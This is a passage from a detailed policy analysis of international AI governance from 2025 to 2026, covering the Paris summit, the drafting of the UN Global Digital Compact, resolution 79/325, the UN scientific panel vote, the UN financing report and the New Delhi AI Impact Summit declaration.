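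Bouverot's answer does not explain why misuse was left out. A lack of evidence that AI can escape human control would be a reason to omit that subject, but not the danger that people will use AI to build a weapon or attack a network. Governments had named both dangers at Bletchley and Seoul, in texts that France endorsed.

### Why the safety wording shrank

Demands from developing countries explain the Paris statement's emphasis on access, but not its lack of a warning about severe risk. Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda endorsed the statement, and all six had earlier endorsed the warning of catastrophe at Bletchley. None of the accounts of the negotiations describes a developing country asking to remove such a warning. Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for access for all and collective global governance, and PMO India's *AI is writing the code for humanity in this century*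 (2025), the Indian government's summary, lists safe and trusted AI among the summit's themes. India helped prepare the summit, but the French had already renamed the event by the time its working group was getting started.

The new American administration is a more plausible cause, and Ó hÉigeartaigh gives it considerable weight. He cites a report in the Times that American officials had demanded that the statement not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the UN. The final text covers AI's energy use and cites UN resolutions, so the French organisers evidently did not accept the last two demands. The first required no concession from them, because they had been playing down existential risk since the previous summer.

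The drafts support the same conclusion. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that all EU member states had approved the statement by 6 February, five days before Vance spoke. The draft in the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) has the same safety paragraph as the final version. The main change replaced a sentence about mapping AI governance, the job of the Indian and French working group, with one taking note of discussions in other forums. An earlier draft may have had stronger safety language that American pressure weakened in January, but the French agenda makes this unlikely.

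French industrial policy is the explanation that best fits the timing. It appeared in the commission's report eleven months before the summit, it accounts for the investment announcements, and the officials who supported it also controlled the agenda. Other European governments had similar hopes for their own companies. Reich also names the open-source movement and DeepSeek as influences. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had alarmed Western governments in January with a cheap and capable model. Its success made the race feel more urgent but came too late to shape the agenda.

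The American election probably mattered most because a government like the Biden administration, which had strongly backed Bletchley, might have insisted on a paragraph about severe risk. France would have found that hard to refuse if it wanted an American signature. By February 2025, Britain was the only leading AI power publicly complaining that the text neglected security, and it declined to sign.

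Paris is therefore weak evidence that linking safety to development makes safety advocates lose their wording. The host government wanted investment and openness, and the language of inclusion helped justify an agenda it preferred for other reasons, so it was not trading safety for development. Ó hÉigeartaigh nevertheless advised against trying to reunite extreme risk, acceleration and inclusion at the next summit, in India. He expected a confused agenda and diluted results on every subject, and thought the United States would more readily accept cooperation limited to the security of the most advanced models.

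Some European officials told CSIS they were considering asking for an end to the summit series so that governments could concentrate on the UN's digital agreement, the planned UN scientific panel and the Global Partnership on AI.

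## How the UN created its AI panel and dialogue, 2024 to early 2026

When leaders met in Paris, diplomats in New York were already negotiating the UN scientific panel on AI that some European officials preferred to further summits. Governments had promised to create the panel in the Global Digital Compact, which the General Assembly adopted on 22 September 2024 as an annex to a wider agreement called the Pact for the Future. In the compact they also promised to start a worldwide dialogue on governing AI, and they asked the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, to propose ways of paying for AI capacity in poorer countries. By February 2026 the panel had members and the dialogue had a date, but Guterres was still appealing for the money.

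### The advisory body

Guterres had formed the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence in October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, represents a majority consensus among members who served in a personal capacity. Much of the body's argument for a UN role concerned countries' exclusion from existing efforts to govern AI. According to IISD's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Makes Proposals to Govern AI for Humanity*, only seven of the 193 member states belonged to all seven prominent recent AI governance initiatives, while 118, mostly in the Global South, belonged to none.

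The body proposed an independent scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue and a global fund "to put a floor under the AI divide". The fund would give countries the minimum they need to understand AI, adapt models to local needs and join international work. The members also hoped the fund would encourage common templates for governance.

Negotiators put a panel, a dialogue and a fund into the first draft of the Compact months before the advisory body published its final report in September 2024. They had removed the fund by the time the report appeared. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026), a New York University paper, nevertheless describes the Compact as an endorsement of the advisory body's recommendations.

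### What the Compact lost in three drafts

The changes are clearest in three successive versions of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*: the first draft, the revision of 26 June 2024, and *GDC Rev 3* of 11 July 2024.

| Subject | First draft | 26 June 2024 | 11 July 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel's reports | Every six months, with early warning when necessary | Every year | No frequency |
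| Dialogue | Yearly, with experts from AI safety institutes | Yearly, among member states | No frequency, open to all stakeholders |
| Safety rules | Harmonised norms, safety standards and risk management | Compatible norms, safety standards and risk management | Shared best practices and common understanding |
| Money | A fund with a target of $100 million at its launch in 2025 | A fund with no target | "Innovative financing options" for the Assembly to consider |
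| UN's role in governing AI | "Central" | "Critical" | "Important" |

The first draft would have linked the UN directly to the summits. It tasked the dialogue with promoting standards on non-military AI safety that had come out of the AI safety summits, and the panel with supporting common definitions and assessment methods. Countries that Britain had not invited to Bletchley would have gained a place to discuss the standards that began there. The two later drafts contain neither provision. The July draft still called on standards organisations to uphold safety, but it no longer committed governments to making their own safety standards compatible.

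Negotiators removed the safety standards and the fund within the same 15 days, so it is hard to argue that developing countries obtained money at the expense of safety wording. The drafts do not show which governments asked for the cuts. A government that wanted to keep the UN out of AI policy would have had reason to oppose both. The word for the UN's role also became steadily weaker, which is consistent with that motive.

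The final Compact restored a little of the fund proposal. ITU's *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence* reproduces the passage, in which governments ask for "innovative voluntary financing options" that take account of the advisory body's recommendations on a fund. This committed Guterres to writing a report but did not commit anyone to paying.

### From the Compact to resolution 79/325

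Costa Rica and Spain led the talks on how the panel and dialogue would work. They held consultations in January and February 2025, then set out the main ideas in the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025). After six months and at least five revisions, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), on 26 August 2025.

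| Subject | Earlier drafts in 2025 | Resolution 79/325 |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings of new dangers | Horizon scanning and early warnings (February) | One summary of existing research a year, plus briefs on particular themes |
| Control of the panel's work | 20 experts chosen by the Secretary-General, with 40 elected advisers (March) | A single group of 40, recommended by the Secretary-General and appointed by the Assembly |
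| Supervision by governments | A "Plenary on AI" that meets twice a year (May) | Up to two discussions a year in the Assembly |
| Agreement among governments | A declaration on AI governance (May and July) | Consultations on "common understandings" |
| Capacity-building | The two words "capacity gaps" (early June) | A detailed topic for the dialogue and a separate paragraph |

CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025) summarises the March draft, which gave the 20 experts control of everything the panel published and let the 40 people elected by the Assembly only contribute. This would have protected the science from diplomacy, but it would also have made the members chosen by governments junior. In May the co-facilitators proposed a single panel of 40 and an appointment committee, half of it elected by governments and half chosen by the Secretary-General.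 CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025) also describes a proposed Plenary on AI, a new standing body of the Assembly. Both the committee and the plenary had been dropped by June.

The June text, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), was the weakest of the series. It only encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts of interest and introduced the rule that the panel's report must be "non-prescriptive". Global Partners Digital, a digital rights organisation, expressed serious concern in *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) about whether the two new bodies would fulfil their promise.

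The next revision that the United Nations published, three weeks later, restored some of what had been cut. It made disclosure compulsory, required the panel to have "balanced geographic representation", and added open-source models to the dialogue's topics. The two words on capacity became a full clause on bridging AI divides and building skills in high-performance computing. Negotiators had copied this clause almost word for word from the Compact, which governments had agreed the year before, including the condition that the work should use existing mechanisms. Developing countries could count the clause as a success, but it added no money.

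On 17 July the co-facilitators sent delegations a fourth revision. In her covering letter, Costa Rica's ambassador, Chan Valverde (2025), placed it under a silence procedure, meaning that the text would stand unless a delegation objected by one o'clock the next afternoon. Somebody probably did object, because a fifth revision followed on 1 August. The most important difference between the July text and the final resolution is in the paragraph on what governments should produce together. Under the July text, governments would hold "negotiations" on a declaration that companies and civil society could also endorse. The August resolution replaced these with "consultations" and dropped the declaration.

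The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote. Iraq, speaking for the G77 and China, thanked the co-facilitators for their work in a "complex and evolving negotiation process" (Group of 77, 2025).

### What the panel can and cannot do

The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years. They must issue an annual report assessing existing research on the "opportunities, risks and impacts" of AI, and present it at the dialogue. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel could write that some models give useful help to a person trying to make a pathogen, and that certain tests detect the problem, but it could not recommend that governments make those tests compulsory. The International AI Safety Report that followed from Bletchley has the same restriction, so the rule is not unique to the UN or a concession to one side.

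The restriction to existing research matters more for frontier risk, because companies hold much of the evidence about dangerous capabilities and the resolution gives the panel no right to see unpublished results or test models. The panel can form working groups and consult outside experts informally. Otherwise it depends on what developers, safety institutes and academics choose to publish.

The Assembly also limited the panel and the dialogue to non-military AI, as it had limited its two 2024 resolutions. The panel's remit still includes criminal misuse and loss of control.

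The Assembly asked Guterres to support the panel and the dialogue within existing resources, and encouraged governments, companies and foundations to contribute voluntarily and publicly. Camelli and de Mooij note that the UN allocated no new money from its regular budget. The Assembly may decide whether the two bodies continue when it reviews the Compact at the session that begins in September 2027, well before the panel's first members finish their terms.

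The Global Dialogue lasts up to two days a year. Governments scheduled it for Geneva in July 2026, alongside an existing UN conference on AI, and for New York in 2027. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, choose the main topics and write a summary. Delegations do not negotiate a text at the meeting. The co-chairs of the second dialogue must hold the consultations on common understandings.

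"Safe, secure and trustworthy" AI comes first among the dialogue's seven topics, ahead of capacity gaps. But the sentence introducing the list gives the whole dialogue two aims, achieving the UN's development goals and closing digital divides. Delegates may discuss frontier models, but the Assembly designed the forum for development.

### Seats for every region, and risk as one subject among three

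The membership rules serve the capacity-building frame, whose supporters object to decisions made without them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and one of the two co-chairs must come from a developing country. Guterres had to consider candidates from countries at different levels of technological development. More than 2,600 people applied, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* (2026). The list he proposed on 4 February 2026 included experts from Pakistan, Senegal, Uganda and Saint Kitts and Nevis, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). None of these countries attended the Bletchley summit. Nearly half of the members come from developing regions, according to the United Nations Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy*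 (2026), which summarises a meeting of diplomats held the day after he announced the names.

The panel's subject matter also serves the frontier-risk frame, though less securely. The mandate covers risks as well as opportunities and impacts, so the panel may give most of a report to biological weapons or loss of control, but it need not mention either. Safety advocates therefore gained only permission to raise their subject with the panel, a weaker result than the membership rules the inclusion side obtained. The panel's focus was still open on the day of the appointments, when China's delegate urged it to treat capacity-building as a "core issue".

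The regional rules may still help safety advocates. If a Pakistani scientist had helped to write a finding about dangerous models, it would be harder to dismiss as gatekeeping, the danger that Pakistan's foreign minister later raised. According to AP (2026), Guterres made a similar argument about equality, saying that the panel's science would let all states take part "on an equal footing", whatever their technical capacity.

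Regional balance can slow the writing and make the conclusions blander. In *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) sought to balance rigour with legitimacy in the panel's design, drawing on experience from nuclear proliferation, civil aviation and climate change. The diplomats and experts at the February 2026 meeting concluded that successful scientific panels rely on a small, empowered core of writers and clear rules for handling comments. The 20-person committee in the March 2025 draft was close to such a core, and the panel could recreate something like it through working groups. Britain's delegate asked the members to agree on and publish procedures for using evidence and managing disagreements.

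Participants at the same meeting also complained that governments had no shared definitions of harm, safety thresholds or methods of evaluation. The first draft of the Compact would have given the panel work on definitions and assessment methods, but negotiators removed that provision.

### The vote on 12 February 2026

The United States asked for a recorded vote on the AI panel. The General Assembly often fills expert bodies without a vote, and it appointed two members of a UN inspection unit that way at the same meeting. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026) gives the result of the panel vote.

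| Vote | Number | Who |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | 117 | Remaining states that voted |
| Against | 2 | Paraguay, United States |
| Abstaining | 2 | Tunisia, Ukraine |
| Not voting | 72 | Other members of the 193-member Assembly |

The American delegate objected to the panel "as currently constituted". She called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition.

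This is wrong as a description of the panel, which cannot regulate anybody and may not even recommend a policy, but it is consistent with the earlier US position on the UN's role in AI. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, reports that in a Security Council debate in September 2025 the United States had rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI". The phrase "as currently constituted" might suggest an objection to the panel's members, but the UN's account of the meeting records no American objection to any of them, and two were American. The same administration let the resolution pass without a vote in August 2025, when it could have contested the panel's existence, and its reason for doing so remains unexplained.

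Ukraine abstained for a different reason. Its delegate supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about Russia's nominee, saying that he had close links with Russian institutions and helped manage a large state-owned bank. Ukraine saw this as a possible conflict of interest, which the disclosure rule is meant to reveal. The UN's account does not give Paraguay's or Tunisia's reasons. Both belong to the G77, so the bloc was not unanimous, although Uruguay, speaking for the group, regretted that anyone had called a vote.

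The usual partners of the United States did not join its opposition. Cyprus welcomed the panel on behalf of the EU and 15 other countries, among them Australia, Canada, Israel and South Korea, and Britain also spoke in support. The panel therefore won broad backing from rich and poor countries, but the country that hosts most of the leading developers opposed it. That opposition is a loss for safety advocates, because the panel needs cooperation from American laboratories and the American safety institute to learn more than they already publish. China voted for the panel, whose scientific assessments may cover Chinese models too, though it hopes the panel will write mainly about capacity.

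### The financing report

Guterres presented the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) in July 2025. It sorts countries into five tiers, from "AI nascent" at tier 0, where electricity and internet connections are unreliable, to "AI developers" at tier 4, which train their own large models. Private investors and lenders rarely finance AI in the lowest two tiers because the expected returns are too small. In 2024, 59 per cent of UN members and 84 per cent of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy.

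Guterres's main proposal was a Global Fund for AI with an initial $1 billion to $3 billion, 10 to 30 times the target in the first draft of the Compact. Over two to four years, the fund would help a group of countries move from tier 0 to tier 1 by giving each a minimum of skills, computing power, data and models, along with a national strategy and a part in international cooperation. By then he had much less authority over the fund, because governments had invited him to suggest one and no longer to establish it.

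Even the larger figure, $3 billion, is modest, at roughly 1 per cent of private investment in American AI in 2025. Divided equally among the 92 countries that the UN classes as vulnerable, it would give each about $33 million. A $1 billion fund would give each about $11 million.

Guterres offered several ways to raise or spend the money, all of them voluntary.

| Option | How it would work | Precedent |
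|---|---|---|
| Grants tied to results | The fund pays countries as they reach agreed milestones | The global fund against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, which has paid out more than $65 billion since 2002 |
| Contributions on transactions | Large technology platforms donate 0.01 to 0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions | An airline ticket charge that has raised over $2.5 billion for global health since 2006 |
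| AI development bonds | Investors provide money at once, and donor governments repay them over many years | Vaccine bonds |
| Debt swaps | Creditors cancel debt if the borrower invests the same amount in AI capacity | None named |
| Shared financing | Development banks lend alongside the fund, or grants reduce the risk for investors in local AI companies | Existing UN and development bank schemes |

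Raising $1 billion a year from the contribution on transactions would require companies to include $2 trillion of transactions at the top rate, or $10 trillion at the lowest. Guterres described the airline charge as an inspiration but said his version would be a donation rather than a tax. Donations are less dependable than a levy on tickets because companies can stop giving whenever they like. The bonds have a similar weakness. Vaccine bonds work because donor governments make legally binding pledges for 10 to 20 years, and no government has offered to do that for AI in the Compact.

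Guterres also proposed a platform where donors would share their plans, and a service to match countries with donated computing credits, training and data. He had a good case for coordination. A summit on AI in Africa had announced a $60 billion fund in early 2025, but many such funds were announced without a named source of money. Even if that fund reached all 54 African countries, another 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might get nothing from recent schemes.

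The fund's design allows safety work but does not require it. Guterres argued that a minimum capacity would help officials write risk-based rules and take part in setting international standards. He did not include testing models for dangerous capabilities or make payments depend on a safety duty. Grant milestones could include such a duty if donors wanted it, such as having a working system for reporting incidents. That would make the package issue linkage in the strict sense. As things stood, poorer countries accepted no safety obligation, so they gave up nothing in exchange for a promise that might not be kept.

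In January 2026 the Group of 77 (2026) welcomed the financing report and repeated that discussions on governing AI must come with adequate financing and technology transfer, especially from developed countries. The UN had marked the Compact's commitment on finance as completed because its only milestone was to submit the report (United Nations, *Objective 5.9*). The week after the Assembly appointed the panel, Guterres asked again for a fund at the New Delhi summit, this time of $3 billion (eTrade for all, *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund*). His appeal implies that governments had not yet set up the fund or paid into it.

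## The New Delhi AI Impact Summit, 2026

Four days after the UN General Assembly appointed its scientific panel, the Indian government opened the fourth AI summit in New Delhi. The summit ran from 16 to 21 February 2026 and was the first hosted by a country in the Global South. Ninety states have since endorsed its declaration, more than any earlier summit text, including the United States, China, Britain and Russia. But the declaration contains no warning about severe harm and does not mention developing countries.

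### India's aims and the seven chakras

A few months before the summit, S. Krishnan, the senior official at India's technology ministry, called AI "probably the last opportunity" for the Global South to become prosperous before its populations grow old, according to the Atlantic Council. On this view, a poor country's greatest danger is missing out on AI, and a summit should help it catch up.

The Indian government therefore wanted to talk less about who builds the strongest model and more about using AI in farming, health care, schools and courts. It also sought a "third way" between the major AI powers that would advance developing countries' priorities, according to Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a Carnegie India essay collection. Krishnan also wanted the public to attend. Attendance estimates range from 300,000 (Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety,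 and scale*, 2026) to 600,000 (Singh and colleagues).

The organisers sorted the agenda under three "sutras", or themes (people, planet and progress), and seven "chakras", or pillars. Each chakra had a working group with an Indian chair and international co-chairs, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2025 Report*. The declaration has one section for each chakra.

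| Working group | Heading in the declaration | What the group produced |
|---|---|---|
| Democratisation of AI resources | Democratizing AI Resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI |
| Economic growth and social good | Economic Growth and Social Good | Global AI Impact Commons, a collection of working uses of AI |
| Safe and trusted AI | Secure and Trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons, a collection of testing tools |
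| Science | Science | A network of research institutions |
| Inclusion for social empowerment | Access for Social Empowerment | A platform for sharing lessons on adoption |
| Human capital | Human Capital | Principles for retraining workers and a playbook |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Resilience, Innovation, and Efficiency | Principles for energy-efficient AI and a playbook |

### What governments endorsed

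In the official text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), governments recognise the importance of making AI resources more affordable and available so that all countries can "develop, adopt and deploy" AI. The Chinese-led UN resolution likewise refers to both developing and using AI.

The rest of the access language is less detailed than in the American-led UN General Assembly resolution of 2024, which listed the kinds of help that poorer countries need. The New Delhi text does not define "AI resources", name a donor or an amount of money, or mention the AI divide.

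In six of the seven sections, governments "take note" of something a working group produced. The word "voluntary" appears ten times. Singh and colleagues count only 25 countries and international organisations that endorsed the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, the main document on access, so most of the governments that took note of the charter did not endorse it.

The Global AI Impact Commons records what a project achieved, how much staff and money it used, and whether another country could copy it. One entry describes Adalat AI, a tool for Indian courtrooms. Courts in Africa are now trying it out, and a shared common-law tradition helps. A health or justice ministry with little money for experiments could use such records. Singh and colleagues warn that the collection needs permanent staff and funding, and they would like it to include failed projects.

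In the declaration's two-paragraph section on "Secure and Trusted AI", governments call secure, trustworthy and robust AI "foundational to building trust" and say that a deeper understanding of "potential security aspects" remains important. They also recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policy frameworks that "enable innovation". The declaration does not contain the words "risk" or "harm", and it does not mention frontier AI, weapons, loss of control or human rights.

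Some press accounts credited the New Delhi Declaration with more than it contains. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, an article for Fortune, listed ethical safeguards and transparency among its ambitions, but the text mentions neither ethics nor transparency. Dawn's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) described the declaration more accurately by reporting criticism that it was too generic to protect the public.

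### How "safe" and "inclusion" disappeared

Two of the working groups' names changed in the declaration. "Safe and trusted" became "secure and trusted", and "inclusion for social empowerment" became "access for social empowerment". The final text contains no form of "safe" or "inclusive".

Singh and colleagues report that the working group on safe and trusted AI had proposed an "AI Safety Commons", a shared global collection of resources for testing and evaluating AI systems in the Global South. Governments recognised a "Trusted AI Commons" instead. CPPR's *India AI Summit*, an account from an Indian research centre, describes it as an open collection of evaluation tools, benchmarks, auditing instruments and frameworks for red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave). The same group produced both proposals and their purposes match, so this was almost certainly a change of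 name that dropped the word "safety" but kept the tools.

The drafts show roughly when the names changed. In December 2025 the working group was still holding official events under its old name, as CeRAI's *Conclave on Safe and Trusted AI* (2025) shows. By 10 February the revised draft in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) had all three new names. The version that the Council sent to member states on 13 February differs from the final text only in small corrections and the missing list of countries, so governments had settled the wording before the summit opened.

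The drafts do not show who asked for the changes. American pressure is a reasonable guess, since the Trump administration had objected to "inclusive" language in Paris and had taken the word "safety" out of the name of its AI safety institute in June 2025. India, which wanted as many signatures as possible, may also have removed the words before anyone asked. Singh and colleagues say only that India did not push to include safety in the declaration.

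### Counting the endorsers

Published totals range from 86 to 92, mostly because governments kept joining and some reports counted only states, while others also counted the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), a UN agency.

| Date in 2026 | States | With the EU and IFAD | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 February | 86 | 88 | First list |
| By 23 February | 87 | 89 | Bangladesh |
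| 24 February | 89 | 91 | Costa Rica and Guatemala |
| Latest official list | 90 | 92 | Colombia |

India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, gave the first total in the Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) has the list of 89, and IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reports the total for 24 February. Singh and colleagues give 92 countries plus the two organisations, but the 92 already includes the organisations.

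Vaishnaw had expected at least 70 signatories, according to TIME. The organisers delayed the declaration by a day to "maximise" the number (The Daily Tribune, *AI summit statement delayed to 'maximise' signatories*), and it came out late on Saturday, 21 February.

The official list includes about 40 members of the G77, against 16 on the Canadian government's list for Paris. It also includes 26 of the 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, all except Nigeria and Türkiye. Argentina, Pakistan and South Africa are also absent, and only 12 of Africa's 54 countries endorsed the text. Sharma (2026) points out in *The India AI Impact Summit, Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from the Takshashila Institution in Bengaluru, that Israel and Iran are both on the list, as are Russia and Ukraine.

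### Why the United States could sign

The American administration endorsed the New Delhi statement a year after refusing the Paris one, but it still opposed international rules on AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser who led the delegation, told the summit that the United States would "totally reject global governance of AI".

The New Delhi text contains little that would conflict with that position. Its initiatives are voluntary, and it describes something as "non-binding" three times. Governments promise to respect national sovereignty and do not mention the UN. The declaration uses neither "inclusive" nor "sustainable", both of which were in the title of the Paris statement. The rest of the text is mainly about adoption, and wider adoption suits the US government, which wants other countries to buy American chips, cloud services and models. Kratsios told delegates that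 real sovereignty meant "owning and using best-in-class technology".

Brookings reads the signature as a sign that the administration may accept voluntary cooperation while rejecting binding rules and new international bodies. This is plausible, but signing required so little of the United States that it is weak evidence of a change. MeriTalk, an American technology news site, went further and described a global shift towards "voluntary safety measures". The only such measures in the text are unspecified and led by industry.

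India had also become a closer partner of the United States. During the summit it joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on supply chains for computer chips, and the two governments issued a separate declaration on AI. If the United States had again refused to sign the summit declaration, it would have embarrassed a host it was courting.

The British signature is harder to explain. Britain had rejected the Paris statement, saying that it lacked clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security. The New Delhi text is no clearer about governance and does not mention national security, although it does use the word "security". Either Britain had lowered its standard or its stated reasons did not fully explain its refusal in Paris.

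### What the companies promised

On 19 February, 13 developers signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* names eleven: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, and the Indian developers BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket. None of the eleven is Chinese, whereas the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai had signed the company commitments at Seoul.

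The signatories promised to publish anonymised, aggregated findings about how people use their systems, so that governments and researchers could study the effects on jobs, skills and productivity. They also promised to do more to test their systems in under-represented languages and cultural settings, especially in the Global South.

The promise on languages addresses a complaint voiced by Abhishek Singh, who works on India's national AI programme. He said that developers assess most models on predominantly English benchmarks, although India alone has 22 official languages (Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South*). *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) calls the promise the first clear commitment by developers to multilingual evaluation and credits years of research and advocacy for it, but notes that it is not binding.

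Neither of the New Delhi promises concerns severe harm, though Nolan's article presents both as safety commitments. The government testing that companies accepted at Bletchley and the risk limits they promised to set at Seoul did concern severe harm. The New Delhi promises contain no threshold and no condition under which a company would stop, and they do not give any government access to a model.

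The New Delhi commitments do not cancel the earlier promises, and multilingual testing could serve both development and the prevention of catastrophic risk. A model that refuses to help with a weapon in English but complies in Hindi or Swahili is dangerous everywhere, because anyone can translate the answer. Ministers at Seoul had already said that safety tests should take account of different languages. The New Delhi promise on multilingual testing would reduce this danger only if companies test their safeguards as well as the usefulness of their products, but the published descriptions emphasise usefulness.

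Opinions differed on how much the commitments were worth. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about loss of control over AI, told Nolan that having any commitments was a good sign and that he hoped they would lead to binding agreements. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute said participants had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever", but none of these discussions had reached the official outcome.

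### Where frontier risk appeared

The strongest official source on frontier risk was the second International AI Safety Report, which Britain released before the summit and Yoshua Bengio presented in New Delhi. According to Brookings, the report covers the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, including agents that act on a user's behalf. It discusses tests for dangerous capabilities, thresholds, and "if-then" commitments, in which a developer promises in advance to take specific precautions if a model proves capable of a specific harm. It also considers the readiness of institutions in the Global South and describes benchmarks as immature. Governments did not cite the report in the declaration. The report was already public, but the declaration's final draft was ready too early for the discussion in New Delhi to affect it.

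Most other discussion of the subject took place at side events. The organisation AI Safety Connect held three. At one, a closed briefing, its co-founder Nicolas Miailhe argued that the summit was a turning point for India and the Global South (CIOL's *AI Safety Connect at India AI Impact Summit* (2026)). Another, at the Imperial Hotel, brought together company executives, officials and researchers. New Kerala's *Industry Leaders Chart Frontier AI Safety Path at Delhi Summit* quotes Duddilla Sridhar Babu, of the Indian state of Telangana, as saying of safety standards in the Global South, "We are writing them here, in real time." Researchers also launched a network for AI safety research in the Global South, with support from Indian and Kenyan officials.

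Brookings found that these sessions mostly showed how hard it had become to test new models, which were scoring at the top of existing benchmarks and gaining abilities that the benchmarks did not measure.

The subject was marginal on the main programme. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, warned that the world was "barrelling into the unknown" and asked for more evidence and less hype. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company all attended. Their companies' joint contribution to the official outcome was the pair of promises on usage and languages. Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, spoke about a different kind of control, arguing that every government and hospital using AI needed access to "the turn-on and turn-off button" because a foreign supplier could withdraw the service. Bengio had a similar worry. He told Nolan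 that countries that doubt a partner should prepare a "Plan B" so that two powers do not divide the world between them.

Safety advocates and developing countries could find common ground in their concern about dependence, since both want to be able to shut a system down or do without it. But Mensch's solution to dependence was for customers to control their own AI, which would not make a dangerous model safer.

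### Did the agenda widen, or did safety lose?

Many Indian commentators thought the summit widened AI diplomacy by bringing in more states. Singh and colleagues argue that it established development as a legitimate purpose of global cooperation on AI, no longer something to consider after safety, and that later hosts will find this hard to reverse. Participation in the summit supports their argument. The United States and China endorsed the same summit declaration for the first time since Bletchley, and more than twice as many developing countries joined as in Paris.

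More states attended than at earlier summits, but they agreed to less. The text contains little that any government would refuse, and Sharma thinks that getting 89 parties to agree made its seven pillars "broad and generic". Chinese participants were almost absent from the summit itself, which overlapped with the Lunar New Year. In *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda of sovereignty* (2026), Research ICT Africa welcomed the attention to development but reported doubts among experts that the meeting could change how anyone governs AI.

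Safety advocates had reason to see the summit as a setback. Singh and colleagues count 15 references to AI safety in the Bletchley Declaration, 14 in the Seoul Declaration, six in the Paris statement and none in the New Delhi text. DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) also says that safety was not a core theme.

Most of the loss had occurred a year earlier, however, when the Paris statement omitted any warning about severe harm. In that statement governments had at least commended the first two summits and noted the companies' safety commitments. The New Delhi text refers to no earlier summit. This was a smaller loss, but it meant that governments again gave no account of whether the companies had kept the promises they made at Seoul.

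The demands of poorer countries also seem unlikely to explain this loss, because "inclusion" disappeared from the text along with "safety". If India had traded safety for development, the language on development should have become stronger, but it became vaguer than in Paris, where governments had cited the "need and urgency" of reducing inequalities and helping developing countries build capacity.

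A more critical interpretation is that companies and the host government gained at the expense of both causes. Some policymakers told Nolan that the summit felt more like a trade fair than a diplomatic meeting. *What the India AI Summit Leader's Declaration Means* (Chandrasekhar and Ávila, 2026) describes a bargain in which countries of the Global South offer their resources, land and populations to help companies expand AI.

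The investment announcements were much larger than anything for poorer countries. Vaishnaw expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology to reach India within two years. Among Indian conglomerates, Reliance pledged $110 billion over seven years and Adani pledged $100 billion by 2035. If they spent these sums evenly, only about $50 billion would fall in the first two years, so most of the minister's figure would have to come from elsewhere. Microsoft said it was on course to invest $50 billion across the Global South by 2030, most of which will presumably pay for its own facilities and services. Google offered two funds of $30 million each, one for AI in government and one for AI in science.

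Some of the burden will fall on people who live near the new data centres. Singh and colleagues cite an estimate that water consumption by Indian data centres will rise from 150 billion litres in 2025 to 358 billion by 2030, mostly in cities that already lack water. In the declaration, governments recognised AI's growing demands on natural resources but set no limits.

The text only partly supports the charge against industry. Its references to adoption, "diffusion" and industry-led measures favour companies with products to sell, and no company took on a duty. But governments also endorsed open-source applications and affordable access, which are less welcome to firms that sell access to closed models. India benefited more clearly. It obtained investment, a place in Pax Silica and a declaration that both the United States and China supported, and it plans to raise its national stock of AI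 chips to 100,000 by the end of 2026. Kenya and Rwanda endorsed the same text but received nothing comparable from it.

Of the three interpretations, this one best explains why the language on safety and inclusion weakened together. Neither cause had previously won money or legal commitments in this series of summits, and both missed another chance to do so.

### Switzerland's plans for 2027

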